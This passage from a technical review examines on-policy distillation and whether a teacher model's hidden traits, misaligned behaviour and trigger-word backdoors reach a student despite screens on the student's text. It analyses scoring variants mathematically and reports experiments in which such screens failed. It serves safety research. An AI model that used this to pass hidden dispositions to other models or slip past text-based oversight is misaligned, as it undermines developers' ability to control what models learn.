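In the last row, the original Qwen3-8B was the teacher and scored the student's answers to general chat prompts. The student recovered most of its old behaviour. It also kept its knowledge of the documents, which the teacher had not been trained on, and answered slightly more questions about them correctly than before. This is useful for a company assistant, but it suggests that developers may not be able to remove hazardous knowledge from a student by distilling from a teacher that lacks it, at least when the prompts avoid the subject.

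*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes the same repair, used as the last stage of training. The developers had trained the model in several rounds of reinforcement learning with different goals, and each round weakened some earlier skills. They then used the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, on prompts from those stages. As in the Thinking Machines recipe, the training used only the log-probability of the sampled token. It needed one rollout per prompt, because the gap between teacher and student replaced the usual comparison among several answers.

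### Merging several teachers

Other developers avoid some of this erosion by training specialists separately and then combining them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a 309-billion-parameter model on millions of examples answered by its own specialised models. It then used reinforcement learning to train separate teachers for areas such as coding, web search, maths and safety. In the final stage, the student answered prompts from all areas, and the teacher for each area scored the answers. By default, the reward combined the teacher's score with a separate reward for the quality of the result.

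The student matched or beat its best teacher on several tests, including AIME 2025, where its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%. It gained less on BrowseComp, a test of web research, reaching 45.4% against the teacher's 51.7%, and its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. The comparison with the teachers includes no safety benchmark, so it is unclear how much the student learned from the safety teacher.

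Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared multi-teacher distillation with other methods on the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scaled the results so that 0 was the starting student's performance and 1 was that of the specialist in each area. Multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94, reinforcement learning on all areas together scored 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers scored 0.82. Averaging the specialists' parameters scored 0.33.

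They also found that a shared origin was critical for stable training. Their teachers all started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the student, so their probabilities were similar to the student's from the beginning. Subliminal learning also works best when the teacher and student share an origin, so developers have a sound engineering reason to pick the teachers whose hidden traits are most likely to reach the student.

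In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialist models. In DeepSeek's view, scoring only the sampled tokens saves compute but is noisy and often unstable, so it matched the teachers' probabilities for the whole vocabulary instead. With over 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a single rollout of 10,000 tokens involves more than a billion probabilities. DeepSeek therefore stores only the teacher's last internal state at each position and recalculates the probabilities from it when the student trains.

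The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes matching the whole vocabulary, for a model of 250 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes doing the same for an open-weight model of 501 billion parameters. One of that model's two teachers is an alignment expert, trained to be helpful and safe. The developers of *Motif 3* (2026) built software that could match the whole vocabulary but chose to use one number per token. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups all the others together.

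| Model | Teachers | What the program compares at each position |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Specialists, including one for safety | Sampled token |
| GLM-5 | Its own earlier checkpoints | Sampled token |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |
| Motif 3 | Seven specialists | Sampled token |
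| Micius-Flash | Four specialists | Teacher's top 32 tokens, forward KL |
| Beam | An agentic expert and an alignment expert | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |

Micius-Flash deserves the closest safety scrutiny because it combines forward KL with the student's own text, the pairing that pushes a student hardest towards whatever it lacks. A finding about the safety of Motif 3's training might well not apply to Micius-Flash, although both developers call their method multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

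### Self-distillation and borrowed changes

The teacher and student can be copies of the same model. In self-distillation with privileged context, which Zhang covers in his survey, the teacher's prompt includes extra information, such as the correct answer, a worked solution or the output of a tool. The student learns to behave as if it had this information too.

In the travel diary example, a developer might add a leaflet about painkillers to the teacher's prompt. The student's prompt and diary stay the same, but the teacher's probability of "ibuprofen" goes up. A screen that covers only the student's prompt and diary will miss the leaflet, even though it is ordinary text that a filter could check. Developers who use this method should screen the teacher's prompts as well.

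*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the teachers for MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi's later multimodal model, include a frozen snapshot of the student itself, which keeps the student from changing much on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar outputs.

LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* reports an experiment on how a teacher's scores alone affect the length of a student's answers. The teacher was a Qwen3.5 model that had learned through reinforcement learning to solve maths problems in about 6,200 tokens. The student was the same model before that training, when it used about 18,700. LMSYS set the reward for correct answers to zero, so the teacher's scores were the only training signal. The student's answers shortened sharply after the first update and mostly stayed between 5,500 and 6,700 tokens. Its accuracy rose from 85% to 89%.

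LMSYS did not train a control student from a long-winded teacher, but it's hard to see what else could have caused such a drop. Short answers are at least visible, so a person reading the rollouts would have noticed the change. They would have noticed only after the update that caused it, because a rollout shows what the student has already learned.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, transferred a change in a model without the rest of the model. They started with R1-Distill-7B, which scored 57% on AIME 2024. Ordinary distillation from JustRL-1.5B, a smaller model that scored 51%, dragged it down to about 50%. They then scored each token by how far reinforcement learning had moved the small model:

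score = log T_after(v) − log T_before(v)

T_after and T_before are the small model's probabilities after and before that training. The score is positive for tokens that the training made more likely, even if they are still unlikely. With these scores, computed for the student's own most likely tokens, R1-Distill-7B rose to 63%. Feng and colleagues tested only reasoning. If the method also works for dispositions, a small and apparently harmless model could change the behaviour of a much more capable one.

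### What a filter can read, and who can get the scores

Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and the Thinking Machines reasoning experiment all began with a cold start, in which the student trains on answers that another model wrote. A student may need one because, in Thinking Machines Lab's example, a model that hasn't been trained on a company's documents starts with a probability of about zero of writing the relevant words. Developers usually introduce new facts through text, but how far the on-policy phase can add them by itself is a separate question.

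An ordinary filter can scan all of that text, and developers already use filters to check quality. Before fine-tuning its flagships on answers by QwQ-32B, the Qwen team removed those with wrong results, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or an inappropriate mixture of languages. The same process could screen for hazards. But removing an answer from the training set does not change the model that wrote it. In Qwen3's on-policy phase, flagships like those that wrote the earlier answers score the student's text, and their probabilities reflect everything they learned in training.

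Some on-policy runs skip the phase of training on teacher-written text, so they have no such text to screen. The LMSYS student trained on its own rollouts from the start, as did the copy of Qwen3-8B-Base whose teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning.

The on-policy phase requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Sampled-token scoring uses a single number per token, which the teacher's owner can provide without handing over the model. Ma and colleagues ran each teacher as a separate service that received finished rollouts and returned log-probabilities, which added almost no time to training. LMSYS's software similarly lets the training program send a list of candidate tokens for each position and get back only their scores. Whole-vocabulary matching needs far more data, and in practice the developer usually has the teacher's parameters. Feng and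 colleagues' method requires scores from two versions of the teacher.

A company that distils its own flagship model already has the access to the teacher that on-policy distillation needs. If an outsider works with a closed model whose interface returns only text, they have to rely on the teacher's written answers. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) works under this restriction. Its teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, supply brief solutions and then expand on them, and the method uses no logits, parameters or hidden reasoning. The student's developer can screen everything that passes between teacher and student.

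Some interfaces might return log-probabilities only for text the model generates itself. These don't support the standard recipe, in which the teacher scores text written by the student. An outsider could request one token at a time after each prefix of the student's text, but this would be slow and would yield a score only if the student's token was among those returned. A company can therefore make on-policy distillation from its model much harder by refusing to score text that users submit.

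The makers of open-weight models cannot control which students' text their models score, because anyone can download a model and run it without the maker's knowledge. Thinking Machines Lab points out that any instruction-tuned open-weight model can serve as a teacher, since the method needs only a function that computes log-probabilities.

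## What the teacher's scores tell the student at each token

How effective a text screen is depends on how many of the teacher's probabilities the program uses at each position. If the program scores only the token the student wrote, discarding rollouts that contain an unwanted word also removes most of the training that pushes the student towards that word. But nearly every rollout pushes the student towards the word when the program scores the whole vocabulary, even if the word never appears in the text.

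### Four ways to score a position

All the variants compare the models through the log-ratio, which the program can compute for any token v, whether or not the student wrote it:

r(v) = log T(v) − log S(v)

T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, as before. The variants differ in which tokens they include.

Sampled-token scoring uses only y, the token the student wrote, and the token-level update is r(y) · ∇ log S(y). Averaged over the student's choices at that position, this update equals the one from the full reverse KL. Sampled-token scoring needs the least computation, and *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as the most common version in earlier work.

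Full-vocabulary scoring computes the reverse KL exactly by summing S(v) · log [S(v) / T(v)] over every token v in the vocabulary. This removes the noise that comes from relying on one token. But it requires storing a probability for every token, and *KL for a KL* notes that training must also send gradients back through the whole vocabulary at every position, which for Qwen3 means about 150,000 tokens.

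Top-k scoring is a compromise that sums over a set K of only k tokens. In the usual version, K contains the student's k most likely tokens:

loss = Σ S(v) · log [S(v) / T(v)], for v in K only

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used this loss in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, mostly with k = 16. *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that the loss biases the update because it ignores all the probability outside K. Luo and colleagues derive the extra term that causes the bias. The student's probabilities always sum to 1 over the whole vocabulary, but their sum over K can change, so training can lower the loss by moving probability out of K. The truncated loss therefore slightly favours every token outside K, including any unwanted ones.

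*OPRD* (2026) avoids this by rescaling both models' probabilities so that they sum to 1 within K. (It describes k = 1 as a deterministic form of sampled-token scoring, but after rescaling, both models would give the single token 100% and the loss would always be zero.)

The teacher can also pick the set. Fu and colleagues use reverse KL on the teacher's k most likely tokens, with rescaling, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* uses forward KL without it:

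loss = Σ T(v) · log [T(v) / S(v)], for v in K only

A token that the student would almost never write can get into K this way, as long as the teacher favours it.

Luo and colleagues split the effect on each logit into two parts. For a token u, where "push" means the rise in its logit per unit of learning rate:

push on u = a(u), if u is in K, minus S(u) · Σ a(v) over all v in K

The weight a(v) is r(v) for sampled-token scoring, S(v) · r(v) for the full vocabulary, and S(v) · (r(v) − 1) for the student's top k without rescaling. The formula also covers forward KL without rescaling, with a(v) = T(v).

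The first part is direct feedback, because it uses the teacher's probability for u. The second part is indirect and arises because probabilities must sum to 1. When training lowers the probabilities of some tokens, those of others rise, and the student's current probabilities determine how much each logit rises. If u is outside K, the teacher's probability for u doesn't affect the push on u.

| Scoring | Tokens with direct feedback | Tokens that move only indirectly |
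|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | The token the student wrote | All others |
| Student's top k | The student's k most likely tokens | All others |
| Teacher's top k | The teacher's k most likely tokens | All others |
| Full vocabulary | Every token | None |

With rescaling, the logits of tokens outside K don't move, and their probabilities change only because other logits do.

Zhang points out that when sampled-token scoring gives the written token a negative score, training makes that token less likely but doesn't specify a replacement. The probability then goes mostly to other tokens that were already likely under the student, which may not be the ones most likely under the teacher.

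### A worked example with one unwanted token

In this invented example, the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and H. A and B are harmless, and the developer wants to keep H out. The student hardly ever writes H, but the teacher would write it 40% of the time.

| Token | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | −0.56 | −0.053 | −0.300 |
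| B | 29.5% | 20% | −0.39 | +0.028 | −0.095 |
| H | 0.5% | 40% | +4.38 | +0.024 | +0.395 |

The reverse KL here is about 0.48 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Its gradient on a token's logit is

S(v) · (log [S(v) / T(v)] − KL)

For H, that is 0.005 × (−4.38 − 0.48), or about −0.024. Training moves against the gradient, so one step raises H's logit by about 0.024 per unit of learning rate. The disagreement over H is large, but the factor of 0.005 shrinks its effect. Forward KL has no such factor. On the same scale, it raises the logit of v by T(v) − S(v), which is 0.395 for H, or about 16 times as much.

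Reverse KL also raises B's logit, even though the student already writes B more often than the teacher would. The student overuses A even more, and when A's probability falls, some of it goes to B. Training will have to lower B again later for the student to match the teacher.

Suppose a perfect text screen discards the one rollout in 200 in which the student wrote H. With full-vocabulary scoring, the program still compares the two models on H in each of the other 199. The push on H is the same in every rollout, so 99.5% of the average push remains.

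Sampled-token scoring is different because most of the push comes from the rollouts that the screen discards:

| Token written | Share of rollouts | Push on H's logit | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.0028 | 0.00196 |
| B | 29.5% | 0.0019 | 0.00057 |
| H | 0.5% | 4.36 | 0.02180 |

The average over all rollouts is again 0.024, as it must be. Removing the rollouts that contain H leaves 0.0025, about 10% of that average, all of it indirect. A screen that misses one H in ten would leave about 19%.

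The 10% refers to H's logit, though, and H's probability also depends on the other logits. When the student writes A and gets a negative score, A's logit falls, which makes H more likely even if H's own logit doesn't change. The screen leaves about 35% of the expected rise in H's log-probability with sampled-token scoring, and still 99.5% with the full vocabulary.

*KL for a KL* proposes a baseline that depends only on the prefix, and a baseline of this kind also changes these figures. If the program subtracts the average log-ratio at the position from every score, the push on H's logit that remains after screening falls from 10% to 0.5%, and the remaining rise in log-probability falls from 35% to 28%. Such a baseline would normally leave the average update unchanged, but that guarantee fails here because the screen removes only one kind of rollout.

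The other variants, with k = 2, come out as follows:

| Scoring | Push on H's logit | After the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Student's top 2, rescaled | 0 | 0 |
| Student's top 2, not rescaled | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Sampled token | 0.0243 | 0.0025 |
| Full vocabulary, reverse KL | 0.0243 | 0.0242 |
| Teacher's top 2, reverse KL, rescaled | 0.0348 | 0.0346 |
| Full vocabulary, forward KL | 0.3950 | 0.3930 |
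| Teacher's top 2, forward KL, not rescaled | 0.3960 | 0.3940 |

If only the student's top two tokens, A and B, are scored, H gets no direct feedback, with or without a screen. If the teacher's top two are scored instead, H is among them and gets direct feedback in every rollout. Both kinds of top-k scoring save memory, but they have nearly opposite effects on a token that only the teacher favours.

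### When the text and the scores come apart

Even sampled-token scoring doesn't always score the token in the text. In one set of runs, Piskorz and colleagues drew a separate token at each position just for the loss, from the student for reverse KL and from the teacher for forward KL. In the worked example, a program that did this with forward KL would train on H at 40% of positions, whether or not H appeared in the rollouts. With either KL, a screen that checks only the rollouts would leave 99.5% of the push in place. Anyone assessing a run that uses "sampled tokens" should therefore check where the samples come from.

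How the student samples its rollouts also matters. Fu and colleagues use top-p sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens, because very unlikely ones tend to lead to prefixes where the teacher's scores are less useful. With a cut-off of 99%, the student in the example would write only A and B, so the text screen would never find an H. But because their method also scores the teacher's most likely tokens, it would still train the student towards H at this position in every rollout.

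One realistic feature of the example is that A and B, which make up 99.5% of the tokens the student writes, both get negative scores. When Fu and colleagues plotted the scores from the first step of a maths run, most were also negative. They argue that this makes training depend heavily on a few positively scored tokens, which are often common filler words. In the example, the only positively scored token is the unwanted one.

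Zhang and colleagues found that in language models, as in their one-position analysis, a training step changed probabilities most for tokens to which the student already gave moderate probability and hardly at all for very unlikely ones. They also measured the disagreement between student and teacher on a fixed set of prefixes before and after many updates. A Qwen3-1.7B-Base student often gave little probability to the tokens that its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, preferred. At those positions the disagreement shrank only a little relative to its starting size, and at some it grew. R1-Distill-1.5B, the model that was trained with reinforcement learning to produce JustRL-1.5B, started with much more probability on the teacher's preferred tokens and learned well at most positions. So reverse KL probably gives the least protection when the teacher is closely related to the student.

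The protection can also wear off. In the example, if the student's probability of H rose to 10%, with A at 60% and B at 30%, the push from full-vocabulary reverse KL would be 0.16 instead of 0.024. Luo and colleagues ran experiments in which the teacher had a backdoor, a hidden tendency to answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger word, and they suggest that something similar delayed the student's learning. In their account, the teacher's preferred tokens are mostly outside the student's top k at first, so their probabilities rise only through indirect feedback. If repeated updates bring these tokens into the top k, they get direct feedback and their probabilities rise faster.

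To test this, the researchers gave the student and teacher the same triggered prompts and counted how often their most likely next tokens matched. In a run with 10 triggered prompts among about 1,000, agreement rose slowly for eight epochs (passes through the training data) while harmful answers remained rare. Then both rose quickly. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the growing agreement caused the behaviour. Still, a check early in training could find nothing wrong with a student that was already moving towards its teacher.

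### How a harmless token can affect a harmful one

The worked example covers one position and treats its three logits as if training could move each of them independently. In a real model, positions share parameters, so training on one token also affects tokens in completely different texts. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent,

change in log S(h) ≈ learning rate × Σ r(y) · [∇ log S(h) · ∇ log S(y)]

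Here h is an unwanted token after some medical prefix, and the sum runs over the written tokens y in the batch, each with its own prefix. The bracket is the dot product of two gradients, and it is positive if making y more likely also makes h more likely. Zhang and colleagues use this formula to study how the tokens in a batch affect each other, but it also applies to a token that no rollout contains.

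If the teacher in the travel diary example was trained to recommend pills, that training may also have slightly changed its probabilities for "flight" or "some". The score for either word contains almost no information about pills, so a reviewer who saw it would have no reason to object. But a training run includes millions of such scores. Their effects on the student's probability of "ibuprofen" will mostly cancel out if they are random, but may add up if they tend even slightly to move it towards the teacher's.

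### Gradient alignment

The one-step theorem by Cloud and colleagues gives one reason to expect a lean when the two models start from the same parameters. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through the mechanism in the digit-reading experiment from the same work, in which the student sees only random inputs and learns to match a few extra outputs of the teacher. The extra outputs and the ten digit outputs use the same internal layers. The explanation goes like this:

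1. Learning the digits changes the teacher's internal layers.
2. The extra outputs depend on those layers, so they change too.
3. To match them, the student has to change its own internal layers in a similar way.
4. This changes the student's digit outputs, although it never trained on digits.

In the simplest case, the result is

change in digit outputs ∝ M · Mᵀ · (the change that would reduce the digit error)

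The matrix M measures how much the digit outputs and the extra outputs depend on the same internal parameters. It appears once for the teacher's learning and once for the student's, with one the transpose of the other. Multiplying a vector by a matrix and then by its transpose can shrink the vector or remove parts of it, but can't turn it by more than a right angle, so the student never moves away from the teacher's skill. If the models start from different parameters, the two matrices are no longer transposes of each other and this guarantee no longer holds.

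In the experiment, a student that shared its teacher's starting parameters classified 75% of digits correctly, while one with different starting parameters got 10%, which is no better than guessing. Training only the internal layers gave 73% accuracy. As the number of extra outputs increased from one to ten, accuracy rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

The mathematical result is weaker for real training, which takes many steps. Li and colleagues show that a term of the helpful form remains at every step, along with two others, one from the drift of the parameters and one from the teacher's other training examples. They assume, but do not prove, that these two terms are noise that averages to zero.

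Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the lean directly in a similar experiment with three extra outputs. At each step they compared the direction the student moved with the direction that would have improved its digit reading. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on about 78% of steps, but it averaged only 0.0075, which means the directions were almost perpendicular. In a network with about 270,000 parameters, like this one, two random directions would typically have a similarity of around 0.002, positive or negative. After about 300 steps, the students averaged 55% accuracy over 100 runs, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

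They then removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit reading. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. This is good evidence that this small part of the updates caused the transfer, at least in this network. The distillation loss would not have shown whether a student had picked up the skill.

However, the researchers needed labelled digits to compute the part to remove. To do the same for a hazard, a developer would need data for measuring it, and so would have to know what to look for. A gentler remedy from earlier work keeps the student close to its original outputs early in training and then relaxes that constraint, but it cut accuracy only to 49%.

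Li and colleagues extend their theory to language models by analogy, with the vocabulary in place of the extra outputs. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the model has only a few thousand internal dimensions, so they argue that nothing limits what the outputs can convey. That argument fits full-vocabulary scoring best, because sampled-token scoring supplies only one number per position, though these add up to a great many over a long run.

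Their language-model experiments did not use on-policy distillation. They repeated the number-sequence experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and a preference for cats, and the student named the cat its favourite animal 91% of the time, up from 3%. The student did so 34% of the time when the teacher answered medical questions instead, and 63% of the time when the prompts were random gibberish. They take this to mean that unconstrained text engages more of the model's internal features than text on one subject. If that also holds for rollouts, a broad mixture of prompts would pass on more of a teacher's unrelated traits than a narrow one.

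In another test, the student learned to match the teacher's internal state on a few randomly chosen dimensions out of 3,584. It still named the cat 50% to 63% of the time with two to five dimensions, but only about 6% of the time with one. A signal this widespread would be hard to remove by leaving out a few suspicious numbers.

### Steering directions and rival accounts

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives a more specific explanation for language models. Telling a teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in roughly one direction. That shift makes it mention cats when asked about animals, but also has side effects on unrelated text, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. These side effects have no meaning of their own and differ from model to model. A student can learn to reproduce them by acquiring the same shift, which also makes it love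 cats.

The evidence is fairly direct. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the training data, students acquired almost no preference for the animal. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Across 16 animals, the preferences that passed to students were mostly those the researchers could also produce by adding the direction to an untrained model. But the shift doesn't explain the whole effect. The main experiments also used teachers with a preference written into their prompt, whereas a hazardous teacher would more likely have acquired its traits in training.

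This account is compatible with gradient alignment, since the researchers also found a small, consistent component of the gradient along the teacher's direction. The account would apply to scores as well as text, because a teacher with shifted activations gives slightly shifted probabilities to whatever the student writes. However, the researchers tested only students trained on the teacher's text.

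Other accounts focus on which tokens carry the signal. An early one held that certain number tokens are tied to certain animals, so that raising the probability of one raises the other's, but later work found transfer even without those tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a finding that transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and that masking these mostly removes it. If this is right, scores might carry a trait more efficiently than text, because the program receives the teacher's shifted probability even if the student writes something else. A developer might also be able to mask these positions, but finding them requires a second teacher without the trait.

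*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also raises a doubt about whether these students learn the teacher's preference or only learn to mention its subject more often. In most experiments the teacher favors the subject, such as owls, so the results look the same either way. For a hazard, this is the difference between a student that recommends pills and one that only mentions them more often.

### Whether the two models need a common origin

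The digit experiments and the theory behind them suggest that transfer requires shared starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by modeling the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a trait into meaningless changes in its output. In this model, only a student with similar internal structures could recover the trait from those changes. This would explain why shuffling or paraphrasing the training data has destroyed the effect in some studies. But the argument assumes that training on similar data doesn't produce similar structures by itself. If it does, transfer might not require shared starting parameters.

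*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* challenges the requirement with thousands of small training runs. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on them. The researchers counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. (They had to retrain some models themselves after finding that public versions with supposedly different starting parameters in fact shared them.)

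| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every count was at least three times what chance would plausibly produce. The effect therefore does not require a common origin, but without one it was much less frequent and usually small. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability.

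The same experiments cast doubt on the random-network account. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies the teacher used, so that order and context carried no information. Between copies of the same model, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Some of the signal can evidently be just a preference for certain numbers.

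These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a common starting point is sufficient for alignment, not that it is necessary. Models trained on similar text may well develop features similar enough for some alignment to remain.

Results also differ on which training methods allow transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found that preferences transferred only with both an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, and low-rank adapters, which restrict training to a small set of added parameters. Training all of the model's parameters did not pass on the preference. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in Pythia-160M when all parameters were trained with a plain optimizer and a much higher learning rate, so developers who update the whole student can't assume that doing so prevents transfer.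 The two papers used different models and model sizes, so both results may hold in their own settings. Neither paper tested full-parameter training at the scale of a commercial model.

A developer could try to avoid all this by choosing a teacher from an unrelated family. The number-sequence results give that approach some support, but the on-policy runs in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* give it less. In those runs, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities on text the students had written, and teachers with a different origin from the student passed on their preference about as well as teachers with the same origin.

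## Experiments that screened the student's text and measured what still transferred

Three teams have run on-policy distillation with a text screen in place, then tested the student for the teacher's trait and found it every time. One team studied harmless preferences in small models and measured the screen closely. The other two studied harmful behaviour in larger models and measured less about what the screen removed.

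### A teacher that brings up bears

The on-policy runs in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, by Tang, Anand and Paulo, are the most thorough of the three. The researchers wanted a teacher whose preference would show in ordinary prose, so they had a Qwen3 model write documents in the style of web pages, encyclopedia articles, medical abstracts and forum posts. Each document covered an unrelated topic, such as an autumn festival or a test for arthritis, and mentioned in passing that people are fond of bears. They trained Pythia-160M on about 8,000 of these documents. After openings like "My top pick for favorite animal is the", the resulting teachers gave "bear" an average probability of 28% as the next word, compared with 0.1% for the original model. They trained other teachers the same way to favour lions, eagles, dogs, cats or tigers.

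Every student had a matching control student that learned from a placebo teacher. The placebo teacher was the same base model as the real teacher and was trained with the same settings, but on documents that named no animals and expressed no preferences.

Each student started as a fresh copy of a base model. The prompts were the first 64 tokens of documents from the Pile, the public text collection on which the Pythia models were pretrained. Each training step was a GKD step with λ = 1 and full-vocabulary reverse KL, plus a screen. The student continued each of 32 prompts for up to 128 tokens, and the screen checked the continuations before the models scored them. Continuations that failed the screen contributed nothing to the loss in that step. The program then updated a small set of parameters that had been added to the student.

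A run made one pass through 20,000 prompts in 625 steps, during which the student could write up to 2.6 million tokens. The screen could read all of those tokens, but not the approximately 50,000 probabilities on which the loss compared the two models for each token that passed.

### What the screen removed

Before training, the screen checked the start of each Pile document for 238 animal-related words and rejected 3,126 of 24,126 documents. During training, it rejected an entire continuation for a single match with the target animal's name or a related word, which for bears included "cub", "grizzly" and "teddy". It did the same for words built on the animal's name, such as "bearish", for the names of other animals, and for general words like "wildlife".

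The researchers counted the rejections in about 400 runs in which the target animals were bears, cats, dogs and eagles. Afterwards they gave a sample of the surviving text to a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and asked it to flag any reference to the target animal, "however subtle". The larger model's verdicts had no effect on training.

| | Students of biased teachers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations the screen rejected | About 25% | About 4% |
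| Rejection rate during training | Rising | Not rising |
| Surviving continuations the judge flagged | 0.29% | 0.09% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 0.25 percentage points in the last row, and the result was within that margin. But the difference is too large to be chance, so the screen missed some references. At these rates, a student would train on about 44 continuations that refer to the animal over a whole run, and a control would train on about 17.

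### How much of the preference came through

After 157 steps, every student that shared a base model with its teacher already gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain was 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the animal, and it peaked at 16 to 43 points after 20,000 to 60,000 continuations. Both the students and the controls became worse at predicting ordinary text, by about the same amount. That damage seems to come from learning from any fine-tuned teacher, so it doesn't explain the preference.

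For bears and lions, the researchers also tried all 100 combinations of ten versions of Pythia-160M, some with different starting parameters or a different order of pretraining data. Every student beat its control.

They then distilled the bear preference between models of different sizes and families, including Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, a model from the chip maker AMD, and small Qwen models. In 26 of 30 pairs the average gain was at least 2 points and clearly above zero. The four exceptions all had Pythia-160M as the student and a teacher with a billion parameters or more. As the teacher, Pythia-160M passed the preference to larger Pythia models about as well as to copies of itself.

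With full-vocabulary scoring, the student picked up more of the preference from an unrelated teacher than from one built on its own base model in 13 of the 30 pairs. The difference was about 30 points when AMD's model taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B.

The strength of the teacher's own preference was also a poor predictor of how much the student acquired. When the researchers moved the sentences about bears from the end of each document to the start, the teachers were about as fond of bears as before, but their students acquired far less of the preference. Writing those sentences in the first person produced the most biased teachers but the weakest transfer. These comparisons used only one animal and one small model, and the researchers treat them as a sign that transfer is sensitive to details. Still, two teachers that answer questions about their preferences the same way may not be equally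 safe to learn from.

### Removing the animals' names from the loss

With full-vocabulary scoring, the preference might transfer entirely through the probability of the word "bear". To test this, the researchers switched to forward KL on the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 tokens from the loss, covering every single-token spelling of ten animals' names, including "bear". The program dropped these tokens from both models' outputs before computing probabilities, so the student got no direct feedback on them.

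After the deletion, transfer fell sharply but stayed above the control level when both models were Pythia-160M, and it almost disappeared when Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M. So most of the transfer in these runs depended on the animals' names, although no text in the loss contained them. Before the deletion, tokens related to bears had appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's.

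The cause of the remaining transfer is unclear. The list covered only the names of the ten animals, so the tokens for "grizzly" and "cub" stayed in the loss and may have transferred some of the preference. Tokens unrelated to animals may also have transferred it, as gradient alignment would allow between models with the same starting parameters. Transfer nearly disappeared with Pythia-410M, which fits the second explanation slightly better, because a word like "grizzly" should have transferred the preference to that student too.

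These runs used forward KL on ten tokens, but the main result used reverse KL on the whole vocabulary, so the runs don't show how much that result depended on the names.

Deleting tokens from the loss could also serve as a defence. A developer who runs the training program can do this about as easily as screening text, and it acts on the scores, which screening does not change. It might work fairly well for a hazard with its own vocabulary, such as the name of a toxin. It would be much less useful against reckless medical advice, which consists largely of words like "stop", "taking" and "pills" that the student needs for other purposes.

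### Misaligned teachers and a model judge

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used misaligned teachers, which would worry a developer far more than a preference for bears. The researchers fine-tuned chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers of one type, such as reckless medical advice or slanted summaries of financial documents. The models then gave bad answers to other kinds of question as well. Each fine-tuned model then taught a student that started as a copy of the original, well-behaved model.

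The students answered 240 everyday prompts on subjects from cooking to law, up to five times each, and went through the set three times. The teacher scored only the sampled tokens, as in the Thinking Machines recipe.

In the screened runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer from 0 to 100 before the update, once for alignment (how safe, truthful and helpful it was) and once for coherence. Only answers that scored above 60 on both scales counted towards training, and 80% to 85% passed. To test the finished students, the researchers asked them new questions of twelve types and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

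| Model | Teacher | Student, no screen | Student, screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1% | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8% | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5% | 34.4% | 33.8% |

The screen made practically no difference. Askin and colleagues wanted to know whether on-policy distillation merely amplifies the occasional bad answer a student writes by chance, and these results make that unlikely to be the main cause of the transfer.

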